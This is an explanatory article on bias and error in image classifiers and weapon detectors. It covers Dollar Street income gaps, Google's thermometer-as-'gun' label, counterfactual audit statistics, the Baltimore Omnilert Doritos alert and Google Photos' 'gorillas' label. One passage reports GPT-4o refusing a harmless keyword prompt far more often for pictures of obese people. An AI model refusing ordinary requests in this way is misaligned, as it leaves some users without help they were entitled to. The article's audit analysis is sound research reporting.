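| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 21.3 | 3.3 |

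Accuracy on low-income homes improved by almost ten points across the three models, and the gap between low-income and high-income homes shrank by more than five. But DINOv3 still makes over three times as many errors on low-income pictures as on high-income ones, a slightly worse ratio than SEERv2's. These accuracies are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who used zero-shot classification. None of these comparisons includes a recent chat model.

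### Income, country, camera and label

Dollar Street's poor households are not spread evenly across the world, as the counts by Gustafson and colleagues show.

| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

More than half of the African pictures come from low-income homes, but none of the European ones do. The widening gap between Europe and Africa may therefore be largely due to income. Comparing pictures from a single country helps separate the effects of income and location. DeVries and colleagues found that accuracy still rose with income among 2,221 pictures from India. Greene and colleagues found the same for homes in the United States, where GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 80% in poorer counties to 91% in richer ones.

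Results from GeoDE, a collection of about 61,000 pictures of common objects from six world regions, also suggest that region alone matters less. Wang and colleagues' largest model had a regional gap of only 2.7 points on GeoDE, with 93.6% accuracy for Africa. However, GeoDE doesn't sort its pictures by income, and its contributors are probably not among the poorest people.

Camera quality is harder to rule out. Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between image resolution, in dots per inch, and classifier accuracy. But resolution doesn't measure blur or poor light, and dark lighting was one of the features most associated with errors in low-income homes. The cause may be the camera settings or a house with one small window.

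Poor homes could also distort the average if they contributed more pictures of objects that are hard to recognise. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, checked this by comparing results across income groups within each category. They used CLIP to find the pictures that matched each category name, and measured how many of the correct ones it returned. Of the 199 categories with pictures from all four income groups, 137 showed the same trend in favour of richer homes. For "toilet paper", CLIP found 86.5% of the pictures from the richest group and 7.3% of those from the poorest.

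The most serious objection to the test is that Dollar Street often labels objects by their use. Some of its toilet paper pictures show grass, leaves or newspaper, and DeVries and colleagues noticed that "refrigerators" in poor homes could be pots and pans for keeping things cool. A classifier that answers "pot" for one of these has recognized the object correctly, but its answer counts as an error.

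Gustafson and colleagues studied such disputes by showing people from several countries the 18.1% of pictures whose labels their annotators had rejected. People from the region where a picture was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for outsiders, so locals were no more likely to accept the disputed labels.

Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, put the share of mismatched names much higher, at 38.25%. Their examples include charcoal under "toothpaste" in Malawi and a straw mat under "bed". The figure is rough, since GPT-4o labelled the mismatches and other models supplied most of the object names. The researchers then replaced the names with descriptions of use, such as "object that provides a place to sleep". This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points per category for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP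 2, a newer model. But CLIP found fewer of the right pictures overall with these descriptions, partly because it matched them too literally, returning plates and cutlery for an "object that cleans dishes".

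## The thermometer labelled as a gun, and tests that change only skin tone

A photograph of a poor home differs from one of a rich home in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a wrong label. In April 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated systems, tried to change skin tone alone. It gave Google's image-labelling service a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, and the service labelled it "gun". When AlgorithmWatch put a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand, the label changed to "monocular".

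### The photographs and Google's reply

Kayser-Bril, in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, describes two tests of Google Cloud Vision. One used two similar photographs of people with hand-held thermometers, which had become common during the coronavirus pandemic. The service labelled the picture of a dark-skinned person "gun" and that of a light-skinned person "electronic device". The comparison went viral on Twitter.

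Two separate photographs can differ in many details, so AlgorithmWatch then used a single picture with and without the overlay. On 3 April, it recorded the label "gun" for the dark-skinned hand and "monocular" for the lighter one. By 6 April, Google had updated the service, which no longer returned "gun". Kayser-Bril later gave the lighter hand's label as "tool" in both *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination* and *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. The service returns several labels per picture, so both accounts may be right.

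Tracy Frey, a director at Google, called the result "unacceptable", acknowledged its connection with racism and apologised for any harm. Frey said Google had found that the service mislabelled some objects as firearms "across a range of skin tones", and had adjusted the confidence scores. Kayser-Bril later reported that the service now showed "gun" only when the confidence score was very high.

A stricter threshold should reduce false gun labels for everyone, though the classifier may also miss some real guns. It doesn't necessarily make the errors more equal across skin tones. The update also prevented outsiders from repeating the experiment on the version that had made the mistake.

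### A learned association or a poor guess

AlgorithmWatch thought the service had learned to associate dark skin with violence. Kayser-Bril mentions research in which classifiers labelled dogs as wolves when the background was snowy, because they had learned to associate snow with wolves. If dark-skinned people appeared more often in violent scenes in Google's training pictures, dark skin could raise the score for "gun" in the same way. Kayser-Bril wrote that this was probably the case, but had no count of the training pictures to support it. According to the later article on Apple and Google, nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit.

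Google said it had found "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology who studied bias in automated systems, tried several images in the service and concluded that the thermometer label might be "a case of inaccuracy without a statistical bias", and that nobody could call the system biased without more rigorous testing.

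A classifier may mistake a handheld thermometer for a gun because these thermometers were rare in training pictures before the pandemic and many are shaped like a pistol. Other handheld objects cause the same mistake. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes a gun detector that mistook a student's book for a gun until the developers added information about body posture. Schools already use weapon detectors, so such errors can have serious consequences.

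The two explanations are compatible. The thermometer's shape could bring the score for "gun" close to the threshold, and the colour of the hand could push it over. Google found errors across a range of skin tones, but they may not have been equally common at each tone, and Frey's statement included no error rates.

Kayser-Bril also cites a case from December 2019, when Facebook refused to let a Brazilian Instagram user advertise a picture because it supposedly contained weapons. The picture was a drawing of a boy and the racing driver Lewis Hamilton, both with dark skin. Without a version of the same drawing with light-skinned figures for comparison, this case can't show whether skin tone mattered.

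### From one pair to two hundred

A larger counterfactual test could settle whether the labels differ systematically. It would have five steps:

1. Choose a variety of harmless objects and photographs before seeing any labels.
2. Make two versions of each photograph that differ only in the skin tone of the person.
3. Run both versions through the same release of the classifier, with the threshold that the product uses.
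4. Record whether each version gets the label "gun".
5. Count the pairs in which only one version gets it, and compare the two directions.

Suppose an auditor does this with 200 pairs and gets the following invented results.

| | Light version flagged | Light version not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dark version flagged | 5 | 12 |
| Dark version not flagged | 3 | 180 |

The false positive rate is 8.5% for the dark versions (17 of 200) and 4% for the light ones (8 of 200). In 185 pairs the classifier treated both versions alike, so these pairs don't favour either direction. The evidence comes from the other 15. If skin tone made no difference, each of them would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. An exact paired test, known as the exact McNemar test, calculates how often 15 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3:

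$$p = 2\sum_{k=12}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{15} = \frac{2\,(455+105+15+1)}{32{,}768} \approx 0.035$$

The factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the opposite direction. A split at least this uneven would occur in about 3.5% of tests if skin tone had no effect, which is below the usual 5% cutoff. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 8.2 points for the 4.5-point difference.

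With a single pair, p is 1 even if the labels differ, because a single difference must go one way or the other. If five pairs differ, all in the same direction, p is 0.06, and with six it is 0.03. A single pair is also weak evidence if someone tried many pictures and published the most striking one.

Testing a few pictures can't rule out a bias either. Someone who tested only five of the 200 invented pairs would have about a two in three chance of seeing no difference.

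The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Twelve photographs of the same thermometer in the same hand would provide little more evidence than one. A low p-value shows only that the classifier treats the two sets of versions differently. The auditor also has to know that nothing else changed before attributing the difference to skin tone.

### What the overlay changed besides skin tone

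The salmon overlay made the hand lighter and redder, and changed its contrast with the thermometer and the background. A layer of colour can also hide creases, fingernails and the shadows between fingers, and add a hard edge where it ends. These changes may make the hand harder to recognise, and a thermometer may look less like a gun without a recognisable hand around its grip.

The lightness and hue of skin can affect classifiers separately. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) tested classifiers on faces edited to look paler, and found that the edit changed the skin's hue as well as its lightness. When the researchers varied the two separately, lighter skin made the classifiers more likely to label a face female, while hue had little effect. Either lighter or redder skin made them more likely to detect a smile that wasn't there. A salmon overlay changes both lightness and hue, so a test that uses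 one can't separate their effects.

Control images could separate these explanations for the thermometer.

| Control image | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| The dark hand with an overlay in its own colour | Whether flat colour and hard edges are enough to remove "gun" |
| A light hand with a dark brown overlay | Whether darkening a hand adds "gun" |
| The dark hand with a blue overlay as light as the salmon one | Whether lightness matters apart from skin-like colour |
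| The dark hand against a lighter or darker background | Whether contrast matters |
| The thermometer alone on a table | Whether its shape is enough for "gun" |
| The original picture cropped by a few pixels | Whether the label is unstable in general |

If "gun" also disappeared with the overlay in the hand's own colour, for example, AlgorithmWatch's result would be weak evidence that skin tone affected the label. An auditor could also avoid overlays by photographing many people holding the same thermometer, in the same pose and light, with enough people for differences in hand size and shape to average out.

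These controls matter because incidental features can considerably change an audit's results. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) altered the colour, lighting, objects and backgrounds in test pictures and found that these distort measurements of gender bias.

Skin tone can also explain less of an accuracy gap than it seems to. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) used two methods to change only the brightness of the skin in real portraits. Lightening the skin of 212 dark-skinned women corrected 5 or 9 misclassifications, depending on the method. Darkening the skin of 296 light-skinned women caused no new errors with one method and two with the other. The researchers concluded that skin type alone had a minimal effect.

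Face recognition systems, which check whether two photographs show the same person, wrongly match photographs of different people more often when those people are African American than when they are white. Experiments in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) found no clear evidence that darker skin itself was the cause. These studies did not test whether skin tone affects gun labels, so they do not rule out such an effect.

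### Black faces, white faces and pictures of weapons

Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested feature vectors for the link AlgorithmWatch suspected. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words or pictures quickly and a faster response suggests that they associate two things more strongly. The image version measures how similar the vectors of different pictures are.

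Steed and Caliskan tested two models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, which had learned from ImageNet pictures without using the labels. For each face, with vector $w$, they compared its average similarity to pictures of tools, $A$, with its average similarity to pictures of weapons, $B$:

$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

They then divided the difference between white faces, $X$, and Black faces, $Y$, by the standard deviation across all the faces:

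$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

A positive $d$ means white faces were relatively closer to tools and Black faces to weapons. To get a p-value, the researchers regrouped the faces in every possible way and counted how often the new groups differed more than the real ones. They also repeated the test with modern objects because the original set included a cutlass and a Walkman.

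| Model | Original objects | Modern objects |
|---|---|---|
| iGPT | d = 0.86, p = 0.07 | d = 0.88, p = 0.06 |
| SimCLRv2 | d = 1.38, p < 0.01 | d = 1.28, p = 0.01 |

All four values are in the direction AlgorithmWatch suspected, and a $d$ of 0.8 is already large by convention. But the test used only six faces per race, with seven or nine pictures each of tools and weapons. Steed and Caliskan treated a p below 0.1 as significant, and iGPT's results would not be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. When they ran the method on 1,000 random groupings of pictures from another test, 10.3% showed a false association at p < 0.1, close to the 10% expected by chance.

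With so few pictures, an accidental similarity in colour or brightness could have a large effect, especially for iGPT, which reduced every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. The models also did not associate Black faces with unpleasant things in general. In a test with pleasant and unpleasant pictures, the difference was in the opposite direction and was not significant.

More importantly, the faces and the weapons were in separate pictures, so the test can show that a model's vectors contain an association that a classifier might use, but not that a classifier would label a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun".

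In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues used four versions of CLIP to compare 374 words with portraits from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 faces. A search for "terrorist" returned mostly Middle Eastern men. The researchers found the same stereotypes in a large set of images and texts used to train CLIP models, a kind of evidence AlgorithmWatch lacked for Google's service. They also found that reducing a model's gender bias can make its racial bias considerably worse.

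### The same scene with different people

The published test closest to the thermometer experiment is by Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*. They used the image generator Midjourney to make 50 scenes, each in four versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. Ten scenes could be read as either criminal or innocent, such as a person in a ski mask or a person opening a window.

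The researchers asked four chat models to choose between two descriptions of the person, such as a skier or a robber. They asked each question three times, which gave 60 answers per race for each model. None of the models showed a statistically significant difference in its answers for Black and white people.

But when Fraser and Kiritchenko asked for descriptions and stories about the same pictures, one model, mPLUG-Owl, mentioned a nonexistent gun in pictures of Black people. It did this for the ski mask scene and for one where the person held a baseball bat. The two-choice questions alone would not have revealed this error.

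The invented guns fit AlgorithmWatch's suspicion, but the researchers don't report how often they appeared. With three answers per picture and question, a few odd ones could look like a pattern. Another model, miniGPT-4, gave the opposite result, describing only the white man in the ski mask as a criminal.

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) used far more pictures, roughly 171,000 generated images of people at work. Within each set of images, the scene stays the same while race, gender or physical features such as age and weight vary. Five open models produced over 57 million answers, and the researchers also tested GPT-4o on a smaller sample. One prompt asked for five keywords describing the person's characteristics.

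Perspective, an automatic tool for detecting offensive language, gave each answer a toxicity score $t$ between 0 and 1. For each set of pictures $c$, Howard and colleagues calculated the difference between the highest and lowest scores:

$$\text{MaxToxicity}_c = \max_g t_{c,g} - \min_g t_{c,g}$$

Here $g$ is the group shown in a picture. For the keyword prompt and the sets that varied race and gender, the average difference was between 0.10 and 0.20 for the open models and 0.05 for GPT-4o. Some difference would appear even without bias, because the open models' answers vary randomly and the measure is the gap between the two extremes.

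The stronger evidence is that pictures of Black men and women produced 40–50% of the most toxic answers in the sets with the largest differences. They make up two of the twelve pictures in each set, so chance alone would give about 17%.

Perspective's scores may overstate how often the models insulted Black people. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may be biased in scoring text about different groups. Fraser and Kiritchenko had found that models often mentioned race when describing Black people but not white people, so the results may partly reflect how Perspective scores words about race.

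GPT-4o refused to answer the keyword prompt for 4–6% of pictures of obese people, about five times as often as for other body types. These refusals may have contributed to its low scores by keeping some offensive answers out of the results, but they also made the model less useful for pictures of obese people.

By 2026, researchers could edit real photographs convincingly enough that they didn't need to generate whole scenes. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They used a Google image model to make ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders, while keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. They then showed pairs of versions to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked which person seemed to earn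 more, seemed better educated or would be more comfortable to approach.

For each question, Chen and colleagues showed the models 2,160 pairs in both orders. They discarded the 19.2% of comparisons in which a model refused to answer or its choice depended on the order. When asked about income, models often chose white men and rarely chose Black women. When asked whom to approach, they tended to choose women, but the ranking of races varied more between models. Because the models had to choose one person, a consistent preference may reflect only a slight difference in how they evaluated the two.

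These questions concern impressions of people, not recognition of the objects they hold. A model may choose one person over another to approach and still recognise a thermometer equally well in either person's hand. Repeating the AlgorithmWatch experiment on a current model would require hundreds of pairs with phones, drills, thermometers and other harmless objects.

Such a test should look for effects in both directions. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven language models on transcripts of emergency calls, without images, in which the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or didn't mention race. Three of the five scenarios showed no overall effect across the models. In the most racially charged scenario, mentioning a Black man mostly made the models treat the call as less urgent. The test didn't include a version with a white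 suspect, so it can't distinguish the effect of mentioning any race from the effect of mentioning that the suspect is Black.

### Flaws in generated and edited test pictures

Image generators make large tests affordable, but they can change more than the researcher intended. *CounterFace* (2024) lists common failures in face editing: the requested change doesn't appear, unrelated details change, the face becomes a different person's, or the picture loses quality. It uses automatic checks to reject such pictures. Chen and colleagues also checked their edits and found that 97.9% showed the intended race and gender.

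Fraser and Kiritchenko admit that small differences between their versions were unavoidable. They argue that it is also a problem if such details increase a model's bias. If the details only make the answers vary at random, the variation should average out over many pairs. Details that consistently accompany one group are more serious, because adding more pairs from the same generator won't remove their effect. A useful control is to generate two versions with the same skin tone and count how often their labels differ.

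Editing can also leave traces that people overlook but a model can detect. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024), models trained on both real and edited pictures tended to predict "woman" for edited test pictures, apparently because of such traces. An auditor can reduce this risk by putting both versions of a picture through the same editor, as Chen and colleagues did. AlgorithmWatch altered only the lighter version, so the picture with lighter skin was also the only one with traces of editing.

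The choice of generator also affects which skin tones represent Black people in a test. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) measured skin tone in generated pictures of people classified as Black and found that the range of tones differed between generators. A test that uses pictures from only one generator may miss errors that affect people with darker or lighter skin than that generator usually produces.

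Howard and colleagues discuss an objection to this method from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and others, who argue that nobody can change a person's race and leave the rest of their life the same. The researchers agree, but reply that their test changes only pictures of people. That is a fair defence of a test for how a model reacts to skin colour or facial features. But real photographs of different groups can also differ in clothes, hairstyles and surroundings. If a classifier reacts to those, a test that keeps them the same will miss errors that affect one group more in everyday use.

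## The Baltimore County gun alert, and the inquiry that found no bias

Five years after the thermometer experiment, a gun detector at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, made a similar mistake. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old Black student, was outside the school with three friends, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home from football practice. Software from Omnilert, a security company in Virginia, flagged a possible gun in his hand. School safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed police still came. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and concluded that the software had shown no bias.

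### From the alert to the police

Baltimore County Public Schools introduced Omnilert in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024, according to Matthews (2026). The software searches pictures from the schools' existing cameras for objects that look like guns. If the score for a gun passes a set threshold, Omnilert's staff look at the picture and decide whether to forward it. The district's safety staff then either validate the alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it. Principals and others also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to a statement and timeline the district released eight days after the incident (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025).

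| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

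The four students sued in November 2026. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their account. They say at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran toward them, several with guns drawn. The officers made all four kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer commented, "It's the Omnilert."

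The software had made its mistake by 7:04, and Omnilert's reviewer missed it. The district's staff caught the error and cancelled the alert, but the principal missed the cancellation. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image, according to the inspector general's report, quoted by The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet. Investigators found that zooming in this way on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

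Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The investigators recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train staff and police twice a year, and have everyone view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The district told them that administrators had received in-person training before the launch, but it had no attendance logs to confirm this. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators that November.

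These changes could stop a cancelled alert from reaching the police again, but they don't make the software any less likely to mistake a bag for a gun.

### The hand and the Doritos bag

According to the inspector general, the software "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat" but reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen was holding something near hip or pocket level that stuck out slightly past his fingers, at a slight angle. Matthews adds that the object's reflectiveness contributed. According to an Omnilert spokesperson, the bag resembled a gun because of how the light fell on it and other flaws in the picture. Allen saw the picture when the police came, and he didn't think the bag looked like a gun.

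On any of these accounts the alert was a recognition error, because there was no gun, but the explanation matters for preventing another. Developers of a different gun detector added information about body posture to stop it from mistaking a book for a gun. At Kenwood, however, posture seems to have contributed to the mistake. Omnilert could test whether it did by filming people in the same pose with an empty hand, a phone and a Doritos bag, and comparing the detector's scores.

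### Why most gun alerts are false

The students allege that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. That score can be taken to mean that nine out of ten such alerts involve a gun only if the developer has checked the scores against real alerts from the same cameras. The share of correct alerts depends heavily on the share of pictures that actually show a gun (the base rate).

Suppose a district's cameras take 10 million pictures of people, and ten of these show a gun. An invented detector flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless pictures. That makes about 100 false alerts and nine correct ones. With a base rate $b$, a detection rate $s$ and a false positive rate $f$, the probability that an alert is correct is:

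$$P(\text{gun}\mid\text{alert}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.000001}{0.9 \times 0.000001 + 0.00001 \times 0.999999} \approx 8\%$$

So about 92% of the alerts are false, even though the detector gets 99.999% of harmless pictures right. If guns were ten times rarer, more than 99% of the same detector's alerts would be false.

Raising the threshold, as Google did in the thermometer case, would risk missing guns. In a lawsuit against Omnilert, a student injured in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville alleges that the company's software was running but failed to detect the gunman's handgun.

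Matthews reports two figures published by the Baltimore County inspector general. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software initially flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. Out of 10,000 initial detections, this would mean about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police.

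The students allege in their lawsuit that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives, citing the inspector general's investigation. But an alert that does not require the police is not necessarily a recognition error by the software. Matthews notes that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A replica pistol is meant to look like a gun, and staff who recognise it as a toy may reasonably cancel the alert. The inspector general's figure counts such an alert as a false positive, along with the one for Allen's Doritos.

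The figure could also make the software look better than it is, because it leaves out the 96% of alerts that Omnilert's staff removed. If most of those were mistakes too, the software's own alerts were wrong more often than the forwarded ones. Neither percentage is a false positive rate. To calculate one, the district would need to know how many harmless images the software examined. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so that number is probably very large, which would make the rate very low.

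### What "did not show any bias" can mean

The inspector general's office had received complaints that the software "targets disadvantaged students and students of color more than other students". It concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias" when it flagged the potential threat. The Baltimore Banner reports that this is because the software doesn't consider a person's race or gender and focuses only on a moving object. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports more cautiously that the office "found no evidence of bias". Neither outlet mentions a comparison of false alerts between groups of students.

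The reported reason rules out a program that takes a person's race as an input or has a rule about race. But the program receives the picture, which shows the person's skin, hair and clothes as well as the object in their hand. Even with the same threshold for everyone, false positive rates can differ between groups if their pictures differ in a way that affects the score.

Poor light could have this effect. The Kenwood alert came about 40 minutes after sunset. Imagine a detector that raises 10 false alerts per million clear pictures and 90 per million pictures in which the hand is hard to tell apart from the object. It treats everybody's unclear pictures alike. If 12.5% of group A's pictures are unclear and 37.5% of group B's, the rates per million are:

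$$\text{A: } 0.875 \times 10 + 0.125 \times 90 = 20 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.625 \times 10 + 0.375 \times 90 = 40$$

Members of group B would face twice the rate of false alerts from software that ignores race.

Darker skin might be harder to distinguish from a dark object at dusk. Group B's schools might also have worse cameras or more evening sports. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) reports that districts typically connect only some of a school's cameras to weapon-detection software, and may have to replace low-resolution ones. Picture quality can therefore vary from school to school.

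The training pictures could also create a gap if the software learned from them to associate dark skin with guns, as AlgorithmWatch suspected Google's service had. It could learn this association even if none of the pictures were labeled by race.

The Kenwood alert doesn't show that Omnilert's software wrongly flags Black students more often than white students, because one false alert for a Black student gives no information about how often the software wrongly flags white students in the same situation. If most of the students in front of the cameras that evening were Black, a false alert would most likely have involved a Black student even if the error rates were equal.

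Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believed after the report that racial bias had played a part. He told WMAR that a white woman walking a dog at the school on a Sunday morning wouldn't cause a false alert, but a Black person walking a dog would. That prediction is too strong, since the software evidently doesn't flag every Black person who passes a camera. A weaker claim, that a Black person is more likely to cause a false alert, would be easy to test with people of different skin tones in Allen's pose, holding the same bag. The district should compare the software's scores instead of its alerts, because scores can show a difference even if no picture crosses the alert threshold.

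Davis also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and the others had been white. The software's design has no bearing on that question. The district would have to compare how staff handle similar alerts about students of different races, because a single incident isn't enough to answer it.

The district has defended the system throughout. *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*, in Government Technology, reports that superintendent Myriam Rogers stood by it in the week of the incident, while community members and lawmakers called for a review. School officials said Omnilert had worked as intended, and the company said the software had detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. After the inspector general's report, the district said the findings confirmed its internal review and praised its "multi-tiered approach"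 to safety. The defence has some merit, since the staff responsible for checking the alert corrected it within two minutes. But a working review process doesn't show that the software makes equally few mistakes for every group.

### Twenty and forty false alerts per million

An audit could measure this directly. Suppose an auditor collects a million harmless images of people from each of two groups, and the software flags 20 in group A and 40 in group B. The false positive rates are 0.002% and 0.004%, which are both very low, but group B's rate is twice group A's.

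The coin-toss calculation from the invented thermometer test gives a p-value of about 0.013 for a split of 40 to 20. The auditor would have fairly good evidence of a difference but not of its exact size, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 3.6.

A camera takes many pictures in a few seconds, so a single student with a shiny bag could set off a dozen alerts. The auditor should count such a series as one alert.

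To find the cause of the gap, the auditor could compare the groups under the same lighting and on the same camera. If the gap disappeared, better cameras or lamps might solve the problem. If it remained, the training pictures would be a more likely cause. The auditor couldn't conclude from the result that race caused any particular alert, since half of group B's false alerts would have occurred even at group A's rate.

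Alerts are much easier to count than harmless images, so a district might publish only the alerts. The same counts of 20 and 40 false alerts can then mean quite different things, depending on how many harmless images were behind each count.

| Harmless images of A | Harmless images of B | False alerts, A | False alerts, B | Rate for A, per million | Rate for B, per million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
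| 1 million | 1 million | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 million | 2 million | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 million | 4 million | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

In the bottom row, the software is less likely to make a mistake on a picture of someone from group B, though that group still receives twice as many false alerts. Enrolment figures can't replace the missing numbers, because students who stay for evening practice pass more cameras after dark than those who go home at three.

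The auditor would only need to record the group for every false alert and for a random sample of perhaps 10,000 other pictures, rather than sort millions by hand. The sample would give each group's share of the total to within about one percentage point. A test on 10,000 pictures alone would be far too small to measure the error rates, because at these rates it would probably produce no false alerts.

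An audit should also record what people do with the alerts. If Omnilert's reviewers forwarded 4% of the false alerts for both groups, the rate of false alerts reaching the district would still be twice as high for group B as for group A. If they forwarded 4% for group A and 8% for group B, it would be four times as high.

### The lawsuit and Maryland's study of weapon detection

*Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) announced the students' suit on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. The claims include unreasonable search, negligence and false imprisonment. The students allege that officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts, and that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot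 without checking whether the alert was still active. They also accuse school officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

The students want damages and a court order that would bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Those conditions mostly concern what happened after 7:04. The Lawyers' Committee's page on the case, *Omnilert*, goes further, recommending that other districts test such a system and examine the risk of racial bias before buying it, then monitor its errors and publish them. Baltimore County's own $2.6 million contract ends in 2027.

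Maryland had begun to study weapon detection before the incident. A General Assembly law, *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), took effect that June and required the Maryland Center for School Safety to report on the available methods. The Center surveyed all 24 of the state's school systems and found that four were using AI to search camera footage for weapons and six were considering it. In its interim report of December 2025, the Center wrote that none of the detection systems it discussed was fully accurate and that a person had to check every alert. It also found no definitive research showing that such systems reduce incidents.

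For the second year, the Center planned to gather formal evaluations of the technology, including evaluations of bias, before its final report is due on 1 December 2026. If this means collecting existing tests by vendors and researchers, the Center can report false positive rates by group only where those tests measured them. The law also keeps information about individual schools and school systems out of the published reports, so outsiders couldn't use the reports to compare false alerts at Kenwood with those at other schools.

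## Black people labelled as gorillas, and audits of animal labels

Ten years before Omnilert's software mislabelled an object in a student's hand, Google Photos grouped pictures of a Black software developer and a friend under the heading "Gorillas". Google responded by withholding the label, and in 2023 the app still found no gorillas in a collection that included pictures of them. Users of an app that withholds a label can't tell whether the model behind it has improved, so most of the evidence on animal labels comes from researchers who test openly available models.

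### The photographs from a concert

Google launched Photos in May 2015 with a feature that sorts pictures by their contents. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, found that the app had labelled a series of pictures of him and a friend, a Black woman, as gorillas. The pictures were from a concert, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). The app had correctly made groups for skyscrapers, bikes, cars and a graduation, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*.

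Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect for social products, replied within about two hours and asked for permission to examine Alciné's account. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". The label was a recognition error, since it named the wrong species, and it was also harmful, because racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries.

According to NDTV, Zunger said that obscured faces can cause such errors, and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. Zunger added that Google's system had once tagged people of all races as dogs for similar reasons. Two former Google employees said in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) that the training collection had contained too few photographs of Black people, and that Google hadn't asked enough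 employees to test the feature before launch. Both explanations may be right, since a network trained on few dark-skinned faces could do worst when those faces are dimly lit or partly hidden.

Alciné noticed that the app used the label only for pictures with this friend, according to the tweets in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* (2015), so dark skin alone probably didn't trigger it. The concert lighting or the poses may have contributed.

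### From one blocked word to all monkeys and apes

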